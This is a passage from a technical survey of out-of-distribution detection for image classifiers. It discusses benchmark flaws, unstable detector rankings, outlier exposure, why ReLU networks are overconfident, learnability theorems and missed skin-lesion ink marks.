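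NINCO and ImageNet-OOD are two attempts to fix this. For both, every candidate image was inspected, and those with known classes were removed. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K and aims to test new classes without a change in style. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) points out that the images in both sets still come from outside the process that produced ImageNet-1K, so they may look slightly different, and a detector could exploit that difference.

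Their own test set, published in September 2026, avoids this by using labelling errors inside ImageNet-1K. They started from 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each image using a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar classes, and a third joined when they disagreed. The annotators confirmed 655 images as novel, such as a Denison barb (a small freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray". Another 962 showed a known class, and 980 remained unclear. Of the 474 images that the earlier project had explicitly placed outside the 1,000 classes, 197 contained an object from one of them.

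No combination of model and detector caught more than 49% of the 655 images at the usual threshold. For classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, the best result was about 36%. With one strong network, EVA02-L, the best detector's miss rate was 3.8 times as high on these images as on NINCO's.

These images are probably harder than most novel inputs that a detector meets in use, since each one misled the people who labelled ImageNet. The training set was labelled by the same process and presumably contains similar errors. If some Denison barbs are labelled "electric ray" in the training set too, the classifier has learned to give that answer, and the fish is not entirely new to it.

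### Rankings change with the network and the training run

Even with clean test images, the order of the detectors can depend on details that papers barely mention. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained three variants of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and compared seven scores on house numbers from SVHN. These are the detection rates at 95% for five of them:

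| Variant | Accuracy | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Local outlier factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type 0 | 94.5% | 34.3% | 39.7% | 53.7% | 52.2% | 42.0% |
| Type 1 | 93.6% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 49.9% | 57.6% | 43.7% |
| Type 2 | 92.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% | 38.9% | 36.0% | 53.1% |

The local outlier factor compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its neighbours are. A different score performs best on each benchmark variant, although the best scores' accuracies are within two points of one another. A paper that tested only one variant could therefore recommend any of three scores, depending on which variant it used.

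Retraining the same network from different random starting points also changed the ranking of detectors. On house numbers, the detection rate of the nearest-neighbour distance averaged 19% and varied by 47 points between runs, while the classifier's accuracy hardly changed. Drawing a different random sample of test images made almost no difference, so the variation came from the trained networks rather than a small test set.

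How the training images were altered mattered even more. The energy score detected 62% of the house numbers when the network had trained on cropped and padded images, but under 4% when it had trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Accuracy was also lower with MixUp, at 89% against 94%. The comparison was more stable with CIFAR-100 as the novel data, where energy came first or second of the seven scores from every starting point.

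SEE-OoD's lead over WOOD is larger than many of these swings. But Song and colleagues measured it with one type of network and three runs per result, so the lead's size on another network is hard to predict.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate some of the instability in the ranking of scores to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained network to gather the features of each class into a tight cluster and to align its last layer's weights with the cluster centres. Scores that use class centres or the boundaries between classes did better when the clusters were tight, while scores based on gradients or on the overall shape of the data did better in less collapsed networks. On fine-tuned transformers, most of the best scores measured how poorly the main directions of the training features reconstruct an input.

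They then used eight measurements of collapse to predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network, without giving the predictor any novel images. They trained the predictor on one architecture, VGG-13, and tested it on another, ResNet-18. Using the best single score for every network performs worse than choosing the best score for each one, and the shortlist narrowed that gap by 55 to 80%. This result is based on the best score on the shortlist, which a developer would still have to identify.

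Changing only how a network is trained can change which detector performs best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a study in which Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, and no detector was best for every network.

### Pre-training on the "unseen" classes

In the CIFAR settings, the researchers control what the network has seen, but stronger classifiers usually start from a network that someone else trained on far more data. Of the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, five had trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K before or during training for ImageNet-1K. SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD both take their novel classes from ImageNet-21K, so those five networks have probably learned to recognise many of the classes that the benchmarks count as unseen. Their features may still separate these classes even though the final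 classifier no longer includes them.

The overlap is harder to trace in networks that learn without labels. DINOv2, for example, trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a linear classifier using its features consistently beat a conventionally trained network of the same size, on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The comparison can't show whether this advantage came from better features in general or from having seen the test objects before.

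A pre-trained network's advantage is real in deployment for objects that the pre-training covered. But the benchmark score overstates how well the detector would do on objects the pre-training missed, such as a product released later.

### A trained class in the role of a novel one

Mistakes in building a test can also make a detector look worse than it is. Balachandran tested a detector that switches off parts of a network and measures how the output changes. On a collection of scanned documents with memos as the novel class, its AUROC was 0.326, which means that when a memo was paired with a familiar document, the detector rated the memo as more familiar about two thirds of the time.

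The detector correctly treated memos as familiar, because the network had learned them as one of its classes and they were also in the data that defined "familiar" for the detector. This mistake is easy to make when building a hard near-OOD test, by choosing a known class that resembles the others and renaming it "novel". Balachandran deleted the memos, retrained the network and refitted the detector, and the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937. The study used 35 retrained networks across documents and newsgroup posts.

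The retraining also led to a quick test for such leaks. A linear classifier given the labels can separate a class the network was trained on from the others almost perfectly, because the network has learned to distinguish them. An ordinary detector fails to detect that class because it lies within the familiar data. The test flags a leak if the linear classifier's AUROC is at least 0.95 and the best detector's is under 0.65. In controlled trials, it caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and gave one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

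Balachandran applied the audit to 24 standard pairs of familiar and novel datasets, built from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and five other collections. It flagged only one, a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the novel data. That pair is clean, but it is hard to separate because CIFAR-10's broad categories are close to many of CIFAR-100's narrower ones. The audit therefore found no leak of this kind in the standard pairs, though it did not include the ImageNet test sets.

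The test doesn't show that those pairs are free of the problem identified in the NINCO paper. One of the novel collections, STL-10, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so most of its images are familiar if "novel" means "of a new class". The test didn't flag this because it checks whether the novel images' class was in the data used to fit the detector, and STL-10 contributes no images to that data.

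### Apple leaves, and an "other" class that worked

Results on a practical task can differ from those on standard benchmarks. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, published in May, used 15,675 photographs of apple leaves taken in orchards, in five classes (healthy and four diseases). Every classifier started from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The methods that need outliers used 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a set of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to label confidently and wrongly. Shah doesn't state which version of FPR95 the paper uses, so the table gives AUROC:

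| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | No | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy | No | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | No | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| WOODS | Yes, mixed with unlabelled leaves | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
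| Explicit "other" class | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The MSP was close to chance on cars and flowers. (For flowers, the paper's text gives 0.58 but the table gives 0.415. These add up to about 1, so the sign of the score may be reversed in one of them.) Replacing softmax with five separate yes-or-no outputs helped a lot without any outliers. These outputs don't have to add up to one, so all five can be low for the same picture.

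The near-perfect result of the "other" class is surprising, given RBC Borealis's warning that such a class works badly in practice. Shah calls it an approximate upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking, saying that it needs labelled outliers from the start. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 outliers, also labelled as such. Those two methods adjusted a finished leaf classifier at a low learning rate, while the "other" class network started afresh from the ImageNet weights. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences produced the gap.

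The test was also easier than its setting suggests. Only the leaf photographs come from the field, while the novel images come from standard collections of cars, textures and flowers. A network that learns to tell apple leaves from everything else therefore detects all of them. The network's ImageNet training had also already included cars and some flowers. A grower would more likely encounter a sixth disease, a pest or a leaf from another crop, and the study includes no such images. Shah had removed the rarer labels from the leaf dataset, and some of those leaves could have served as a harder test.

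Training was less reliable than it appears from the final scores. Outlier exposure did not converge when Shah trained the classifier from scratch. WOODS cut validation accuracy by 20% until Shah capped one of its penalty terms. Cars were about as hard to detect as flowers for most methods, although a person would call cars far-OOD and flowers near-OOD.

### Learning the dataset instead of novelty

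When training outliers and test images come from the same source, a detector can score well by recognising the source. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers came from the same classes as the test outliers. *OpenOOD v1.5* notes that this turned the task into ordinary supervised classification, and keeps the two sets of classes separate.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much difference the source makes. They took already trained classifiers and fitted a new score on familiar and novel images in two ways. In the usual way, the novel images for fitting and testing are different images from the same dataset. In the stricter way, the whole test dataset is missing from the fitting, which uses the other novel datasets instead. These are the AUROCs for a linear score on the classifier's features, next to a score that needs no novel images:

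| Familiar dataset | No fitting | Same dataset in fitting and test | Test dataset withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The apparent gain shrank by about three quarters on ImageNet-1K and disappeared on CIFAR-100, where the fitted score did worse on a new dataset than the score without fitting.

A little geometry explains the loss. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the centre of the familiar features to the centre of novel dataset $t$, in units where the familiar data have the same spread in every direction. A linear score fitted on dataset $t$ points straight along $\Delta_t$. If it is fitted on other datasets, it points along their average displacement, at an angle $\theta_t$ to $\Delta_t$. The separation between familiar and novel images, in standard deviations, then shrinks by

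$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

The average cosine was 0.418 for inputs that identify which familiar class an image lies near, as the raw features do. At a displacement of 3, this would reduce the separation from 3 to 1.25 and the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.81. For inputs that do not identify the class, such as a sorted list of distances to all class centres, the average cosine was 0.910, and the AUROC would fall only to 0.97.

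In the food classifier, selfies might lie near the pizzas and shoes near the salads. A score fitted on selfies could learn to flag a particular region near the pizzas, which wouldn't help detect shoes. If its only inputs were sorted distances to the classes, it could not single out pizza and would have to use a pattern that applies to any class, such as an unusually large distance to the nearest one.

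Lee and Kang fitted scores to fixed classifiers, so the size of the loss may differ for outlier exposure or SEE-OoD, which retrain the network. But retraining can fail in the same way, as the classifier that learned to reject house numbers but not other photographs shows. Lee and Kang also found that the loss shrank as they fitted the score on more datasets of novel inputs. They found no loss when they chose a single constant on OpenOOD's validation set, so light tuning of that kind seems safe.

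### What a fair test of supervised exploration would withhold

Supervised exploration is supposed to find kinds of novel input that nobody supplied, so a test must include kinds that were completely withheld from training, not just new images of a supplied class. The SEE-OoD experiments did withhold ankle boots, but the boots came from the same small dataset as the bags used in training. A stricter test, suggested by Lee and Kang's procedure, would use each novel dataset in turn as the test set and draw the training outliers only from the others.

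The result should be compared with two baselines. The first is the same classifier trained without outliers, which shows whether the outliers help at all on an unfamiliar source. The second is the same classifier trained with the same outliers for the same number of steps, but with the generator or search switched off. The SEE-OoD experiments lacked this second control.

The withheld dataset should also play no part in choosing the loss weights, the learning rate or the moment to stop training.

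A pre-trained model can also give a detector knowledge of the kinds of object withheld for testing. A diffusion model that can generate shoes, or a language model that lists "shoe" among its suggested outliers, learned about shoes from its own training data. Developers can use that knowledge, but a test on shoes then measures what the pre-trained model already covers. Testing the search itself would require novel images from outside that coverage, such as objects that appeared after the model's training ended. If people label inputs during the search, as in methods that use human feedback, those inputs must also exclude the withheld kinds.

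Because rankings shift with the network and the starting point, one run per condition would be weak evidence. Testing every combination of six novel datasets, two networks and five starting points, with and without the search, takes 120 training runs. Training without outliers doesn't depend on which dataset is withheld, so it adds only 10 more. This is a manageable amount of computing for a network as small as the ResNet-18 in the CIFAR settings.

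## Why classifiers are confident on novel inputs

Most detectors use a classifier's features or outputs, so they miss a novel input whenever the classifier responds to it as it would to a familiar one. This can happen even when the input looks nothing like the training data.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the most common networks eventually become more confident, rather than less, as inputs move further from the training data. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

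Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that it moves away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can't enter it again. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must end up in one of them for good. The logits there are

$$f_i(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_i \cdot x + a_i$$

where $v_i$ and $a_i$ are the weights and the constant for class $i$ in that region. The class with the largest $v_i \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others in proportion to $\alpha$, and its probability approaches 1.

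Consider a two-class example that ignores the constants, with an input already in its final region. If the logit gap is 2 at the original scale, the classifier's confidence is 88%. At twice the scale, the gap is 4 and the confidence is 98%. At five times the scale, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%.

The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two classes have identical weights in any region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider almost certain to be met in a normally trained network. It describes only what eventually happens, so confidence can still dip before then as the line crosses from one region to another.

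Pixel values have a maximum, so images can't be scaled up forever and the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues tested whether the effect matters anyway. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then cut the values back to the valid range, which at the median factor leaves about 88% of the colour values at their maximum. The classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images, and classifiers for three other datasets gave similar results.

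Some classifiers give less confident predictions far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the probabilities are close to uniform. Hein and colleagues describe finding ordinary neural networks with this property as an important open problem.

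They also conclude that no method working only on the classifier's output can identify these distant inputs. This is right for the MSP but too strong in general. All the logits can fall while the gaps between them widen, and the energy score then rises and flags the input. The Mahalanobis distance is more dependable here. Because the last layer is linear, the gaps can grow without limit only if the features do too, and the distance to every class mean grows with them. (The nearest-neighbour score can lose this signal, because it scales all feature vectors to length one.)

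Hein and colleagues also tried to train the overconfidence away. They generated noise images, partly by shuffling the pixels of training images, and trained the classifier to be unsure about them. In a second version, called ACET, they first changed each noise image slightly to make the classifier as confident as possible, much as DivOE later did with real outliers. These are the AUROCs of the MSP for CIFAR-10:

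| Novel images | Normal training | Noise | ACET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Classrooms | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |

Plain noise was not enough to protect the classifier from altered noise, so searching around the outliers helped. Both versions, with and without the search, also improved detection of house numbers, but not of CIFAR-100 objects or classrooms. Those photographs are much like the training images, so distance from the training data can't be the main cause of the classifier's confidence on them.

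### Features that separate only the known classes

A classifier learns whatever helps it tell its own classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes a classifier the wrong basis for a detector. A feature-based score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a logit-based score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. The extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, contains the experiments.

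In the simplest experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network could classify its training images without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Similarly, if the food classifier recognised pizza by a brown, curved edge, it might give a brown shoe the features of a pizza.

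Overlapping features defeat logit-based scores too, because the logits are computed from the features.

To estimate how much of the error comes from such overlap, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from novel features using labelled examples of both. They did this for four networks trained on ImageNet-1K and three sets of novel images. The oracle should do better than any real detector, because real detectors have no labelled examples of the novel inputs they will receive. It still made errors on the harder sets, and the researchers treat those errors as irreducible for every feature-based method.

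That is a good working estimate but not a strict bound, because the oracle is a linear classifier. If the novel features evenly surrounded the familiar ones, the oracle would do no better than chance, even though distance from the centre could separate them perfectly.

The limit also applies only to a fixed network. Outlier exposure and SEE-OoD train the features as well, so outliers can lead the network to learn distinctions it would otherwise ignore. Including foxes and wolves among the outliers might teach the three-class network to rely on more than fur. This could explain SEE-OoD's success with ankle boots, though Song and colleagues did not examine the features.

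### Finding the useful directions

The features often contain the information needed to separate novel inputs from familiar ones, but detectors without labels fail to use it. Balachandran found this in 19 settings without leaks, where the scores came from the network's responses when parts of it were switched off. A linear classifier trained with labels separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. With posts about Mac hardware as the novel class, the labelled classifier reached 0.88, while the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

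Li and colleagues measured how much a better choice of directions would help. They pooled the familiar and novel features and computed their principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. A developer would need novel examples to achieve this gain, both to compute the directions and to choose how many to keep.

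Unnecessary directions can make novel inputs much harder to detect. Suppose the familiar features are Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, and the novel ones differ only by a shift of 4 standard deviations along one direction. A score that used only this direction would have an AUROC of 0.998. The Mahalanobis score adds up the squared deviations in all $d$ directions. For familiar inputs, this sum has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, and the shift adds 16 to the mean. With 32 directions, 16 is two standard deviations and the AUROC is about 0.88. With 512 directions, 16 is only half a standard deviation and the AUROC drops to about 0.64.

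The useful directions also differ from one novel dataset to the next. For one transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs. Lee and Kang found the same pattern when they fitted a score on some datasets and tested it on another.

Supervised exploration has the same problem. From a few real outliers, the detector learns which directions matter for inputs of that kind. If the search then produces only variations on those outliers, it reinforces the same directions, and the detector may get worse at detecting everything else. To improve detection of other kinds, the search has to produce samples that differ from familiar inputs in new ways, and nothing in SEE-OoD's objective rewards that.

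### Uncertainty about the label

Softmax probabilities answer a narrower question than people tend to assume. Pei, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning* (2022), point out that a classifier trained only on familiar data estimates the probability of each class on the assumption that the input is familiar. The probability that a photograph really shows a pizza is approximately

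$$p(\text{pizza} \mid x) \approx p(\text{pizza} \mid x, \text{familiar}) \times p(\text{familiar} \mid x)$$

The classifier supplies only the first factor, the probability of each dish given that the photograph shows one of the four. If it gives a photograph of a shoe a pizza probability of 0.96, and the chance that the photograph shows any of the four dishes is 5%, then the probability that it shows pizza is 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048. Pizza may even be the best of the four answers.

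Pei and colleagues trained a digit classifier with only two features so that they could plot its feature space on a plane. The digits occupied a few narrow areas of the plane, but the classifier was highly confident almost everywhere.

Label uncertainty is an unreliable sign of novelty because familiar inputs can be ambiguous and novel inputs can fit one known class very well.

Li and colleagues found evidence of both. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, so a good classifier should divide its probability among those classes. The logit-based scores distinguished these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of about 0.6, so a detector set to catch the novel images would also flag many of these photographs.

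To demonstrate the opposite error, they trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and showed it dogs. It classified many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Larger networks made similar mistakes. For networks trained on all of ImageNet-1K, the logit-based scores were close to chance on the "striped" class in a collection of textures. Across 14 networks and three sets of novel images, the MSP's detection rate at 95% averaged 33.5%, and the energy, entropy and largest-logit scores all averaged under 40%.

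They also tested a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual threshold, the four scores flagged between 4.3% and 5.0% of examples from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, which is no more than the 5% a detector would flag if it ignored its input. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is covariate shift, and the model may have been right to answer. The results on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, are better evidence. The scores flagged 12 to 17% of those examples.

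### What outlier exposure changes

According to Li and colleagues, outlier exposure doesn't fix the underlying mismatch, because the classifier still has to represent novelty as uncertainty about the label.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out exactly what the mixture looks like. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that an input is familiar rather than a training outlier, and $p(y \mid x, \text{familiar})$ the correct class probabilities for familiar inputs. With $K$ classes, the prediction that minimises the outlier exposure loss (with the outlier weight matched to the share of outliers) is

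$$p_y(x) = q(x)\, p(y \mid x, \text{familiar}) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

The top probability therefore mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the food classifier is given a dish that is certainly familiar but equally likely to be pizza or salad. The top probability is 0.5. If it is instead given a picture that has a one-third chance of being familiar, and is clearly a pizza if it is familiar, the top probability is $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac14$, which is also 0.5, so the MSP can't distinguish an ambiguous dish from a picture that is probably novel.

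Energy fine-tuning avoids this mixing in principle, because at its optimum the energy depends only on $q(x)$. With margins of −23 and −5, the ambiguous dish would have an energy of −23 and the probable outlier one of −11. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that outlier exposure, energy fine-tuning and an explicit outlier class performed similarly on CIFAR when trained in the same way, so the mixing seems to do little harm in practice, at least on those datasets.

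The choice of outliers is a more serious limit. The formula defines the best prediction only where familiar inputs or training outliers can occur. Random noise would cover every possible image, but Bitterwolf and colleagues show that a detector trained with noise as its outliers would rank inputs by how probable they are under the familiar distribution. There is also little reason to expect that learning to reject noise would help a detector reject photographs of new classes.

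Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 597 ImageNet classes as the outliers. It improved detection on most of the test sets with new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. It also made the classifier less accurate, by more than 10% on familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, such as blurred or noisy photographs and images from other collections. Part of this drop may occur because small differences decide which class comes first when the probabilities are almost uniform.

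Hendrycks and colleagues used the same outlier weight and lost hardly any accuracy on ordinary test images, but they mostly fine-tuned classifiers that were already trained. Li and colleagues trained with outliers for 100 passes, so the training schedule could explain the difference.

Supervised exploration could reduce a classifier's accuracy because the search is meant to make the classifier unsure about more inputs. If the search expands too far, the classifier could also become unsure about familiar inputs, such as a photo of soup in bad light. Without accuracy figures, it's unknown whether this happens with SEE-OoD.

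### Ensembles, an "unseen" class and larger networks

Ensemble methods train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. The idea is that limited data leave some doubt about the right parameters, and that this doubt is greatest far from the data. Li and colleagues object that the doubt disappears as familiar data accumulate, while novel inputs remain just as novel. They demonstrated this by estimating the uncertainty in the weights of a final layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks from fixed features. As they added training data, detection got worse until it was close to that of a single model.

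The experiment is less convincing for complete networks. Many networks can agree on all the familiar data and still disagree about a novel input such as a shoe, so some disagreement could remain even with unlimited familiar data. If it does, a search could use it to find inputs on which each network is confident but the networks contradict one another. SEE-OoD has only one classifier, so it can't detect such contradictions.

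Adding an "unseen" class lets a model label an input as novel directly. Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and tested it on the other 96 classes. It usually classified bottles and cans as unseen, because they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The network was trained on only two kinds of outlier, which is very few. Shah's apple-leaf classifier shows that the extra class can work extremely well when the outliers are varied and the novel inputs are easy to detect.

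Supervised exploration would need to find inputs like the hamsters. A search that starts from cups can easily reach bottles, but SEE-OoD's generator would avoid a hamster that the classifier confidently labels "porcupine".

Larger networks trained on more data learn more features, including some that happen to distinguish new classes, so detection improves with scale, but slowly. In Li and colleagues' comparison, MSP detected 44% of ImageNet-OOD images with the largest network, a version of DINOv2 trained on data from across the internet, compared with 23% for a ResNet-50. Even with labelled novel examples, the oracle's AUROC on the DINOv2 features was more than 5 points short of perfect, and the best practical score did worse than the oracle at every network size. Richer features would give supervised exploration more ways to separate new classes from known ones, but the detector would still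 need outliers that train it to use the right features.

Combining feature-based and logit-based scores didn't help consistently either. It improved detection of textures for many networks but offered no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

### Why an imperfect detector can still be worth having

A detector can be useful without recognising every novel input. The MSP's average detection rate of 33.5% is poor, but it is almost seven times the false-alarm rate of 5%. Label uncertainty and novelty are different, but they often occur together. An operator who knows which shifts are likely, such as selfies sent to a food classifier, can test the detector on those and decide whether it catches enough of them. *Position* shows that such detectors have no general basis for success, but this doesn't rule out success on particular shifts.

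Real outliers also supply information that the familiar data lack. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the ideal classifier trained to separate familiar inputs from outliers computes $q(x)$, and that no other score can rank further inputs from those two distributions better. If a developer's outliers are representative, $q(x)$ is therefore the right quantity for the detector to estimate. Li and colleagues call an extra class for everything else the most natural solution, provided that its examples represent what the detector will encounter. They consider it unrealistic to get such examples in many cases, including driving, where each strange object may be different from the last.

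So the argument is much stronger against detectors trained only on familiar data than against those that also use real outliers. For supervised exploration, the remaining dispute is over how well a few outliers can represent the kinds that nobody collected. Generalization from bags to ankle boots is evidence that they sometimes do, but a small, badly chosen set does not, judging by the hamsters mistaken for porcupines.

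Another position paper, *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*, proposes using detectors to check a system while it runs rather than to recognise new classes.

### When detection is learnable

The difficulty can also be stated as a theorem. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), ask whether an algorithm that trains only on familiar data can be sure to succeed against a whole range of possible novel distributions. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest error that any available rule could achieve. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is novel, the error of a rule is

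$$R^\alpha = (1-\alpha)\, R^{\text{in}} + \alpha\, R^{\text{out}}$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its error on familiar inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ its error on novel ones.

Their first negative result applies to familiar and novel distributions that overlap. In the extreme case, familiar and novel inputs look exactly alike. The best rule then accepts everything if almost all inputs are familiar and flags everything if almost all are novel. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly every time. The theorem assumes that the share of novel inputs is unknown and that the available rules include one with no errors on the familiar data and one with no errors on the novel data. If the share is known in advance, detection can be learnable despite some overlap.

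Detection can be impossible even without any overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for rules that satisfy three conditions:

- for every input, at least one available rule flags it;
- at least one rule accepts infinitely many inputs;
- the rules have limited flexibility, in the sense of a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way).

Neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension, and in ordinary supervised learning that normally guarantees learnability.

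For fully connected networks and non-overlapping distributions, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite, as long as the network is large enough. Digital images meet the finiteness condition, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take about $10^{7398}$ different values. The network would have to be able to represent almost every way of dividing these into familiar and novel, so the guarantee is of no practical use at that size.

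A more useful condition applies when the inputs are bounded and only finitely many familiar distributions are possible. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each familiar distribution, a single rule comes arbitrarily close to the best possible error on the familiar data and on every novel distribution that might accompany them. Such a rule is easier to find when the range of novel distributions is narrow. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to AUROC and again found impossibility results, so avoiding a fixed threshold doesn't remove the problem. The researchers conclude that one detector shouldn't be expected to work everywhere.

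Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result in one respect. They proved that non-overlapping distributions do not guarantee that detection can be learned, even if the detector may use any rule and the amount of data needed may depend on the distribution. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the training data do not determine whether a gap contains familiar or novel inputs. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is novel, every algorithm has an expected error of at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on some pair of distributions. When 10% of inputs are novel, this bound is 9%, one percentage point below the error of a detector that accepts everything.

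They also found natural assumptions under which detection works. If every novel input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from all familiar ones, a detector can accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and it flags fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. This is close to using the nearest-neighbour score with a fixed threshold. But the detector can need a very large number of examples. If the familiar data fill a ten-dimensional region, halving $\tau$ requires roughly 1,000 times as many examples to cover it, which is one reason near-OOD inputs are harder to detect.

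Detection is also learnable without a minimum distance between familiar and novel inputs if their distributions don't overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly. Little of the smoothly varying data can then lie close to the other kind. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have properties like these. A developer usually can't check whether the next novel input will share them.

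All these theorems assume that the algorithm trains without outliers, so they don't directly cover supervised exploration. Real outliers narrow the possibilities, but we can't conclude anything from them about other kinds of novel input without assuming some link between the two kinds. W-DOE makes that assumption explicit with its radius. SEE-OoD depends on a less precise assumption, that a classifier trained to be uncertain near a few outliers will also be uncertain on other novel inputs, but not on familiar ones.

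## Measured cases in which detectors miss errors

Some differences from the training data barely affect a detector's score. For a classifier of skin lesions, black ink beside the lesion is harder to detect than red ink, although red is closer to the lesion's colour.

### Ink in the wrong colour

Anthony, Liang and colleagues found this pattern in most of the 40 detectors they tested for *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026). The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts and often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walk through. Later experiments showed that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching.

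The main tests use a public collection of skin photographs. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to classify lesions as malignant or benign, using only photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They sorted photographs with ink or charts by colour and tested whether detectors could flag them.

Ink on a photograph doesn't change whether the lesion is malignant or benign, so this is covariate shift. Many researchers would rather have the classifier handle such shifts, but Anthony and colleagues argue that ink can hide what the classifier needs. The classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink, so a detector that misses the ink can let a wrong diagnosis through.

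These are AUROCs averaged over 25 trained networks. The chart colours that resemble lesions are red, orange and yellow. The red-ink figures in the last two rows are derived from the average gaps in the paper.

| Method | Red ink | Other ink | Lesion-like charts | Other charts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.575 | 0.554 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
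| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.706 | 0.673 | 0.703 | 0.679 |
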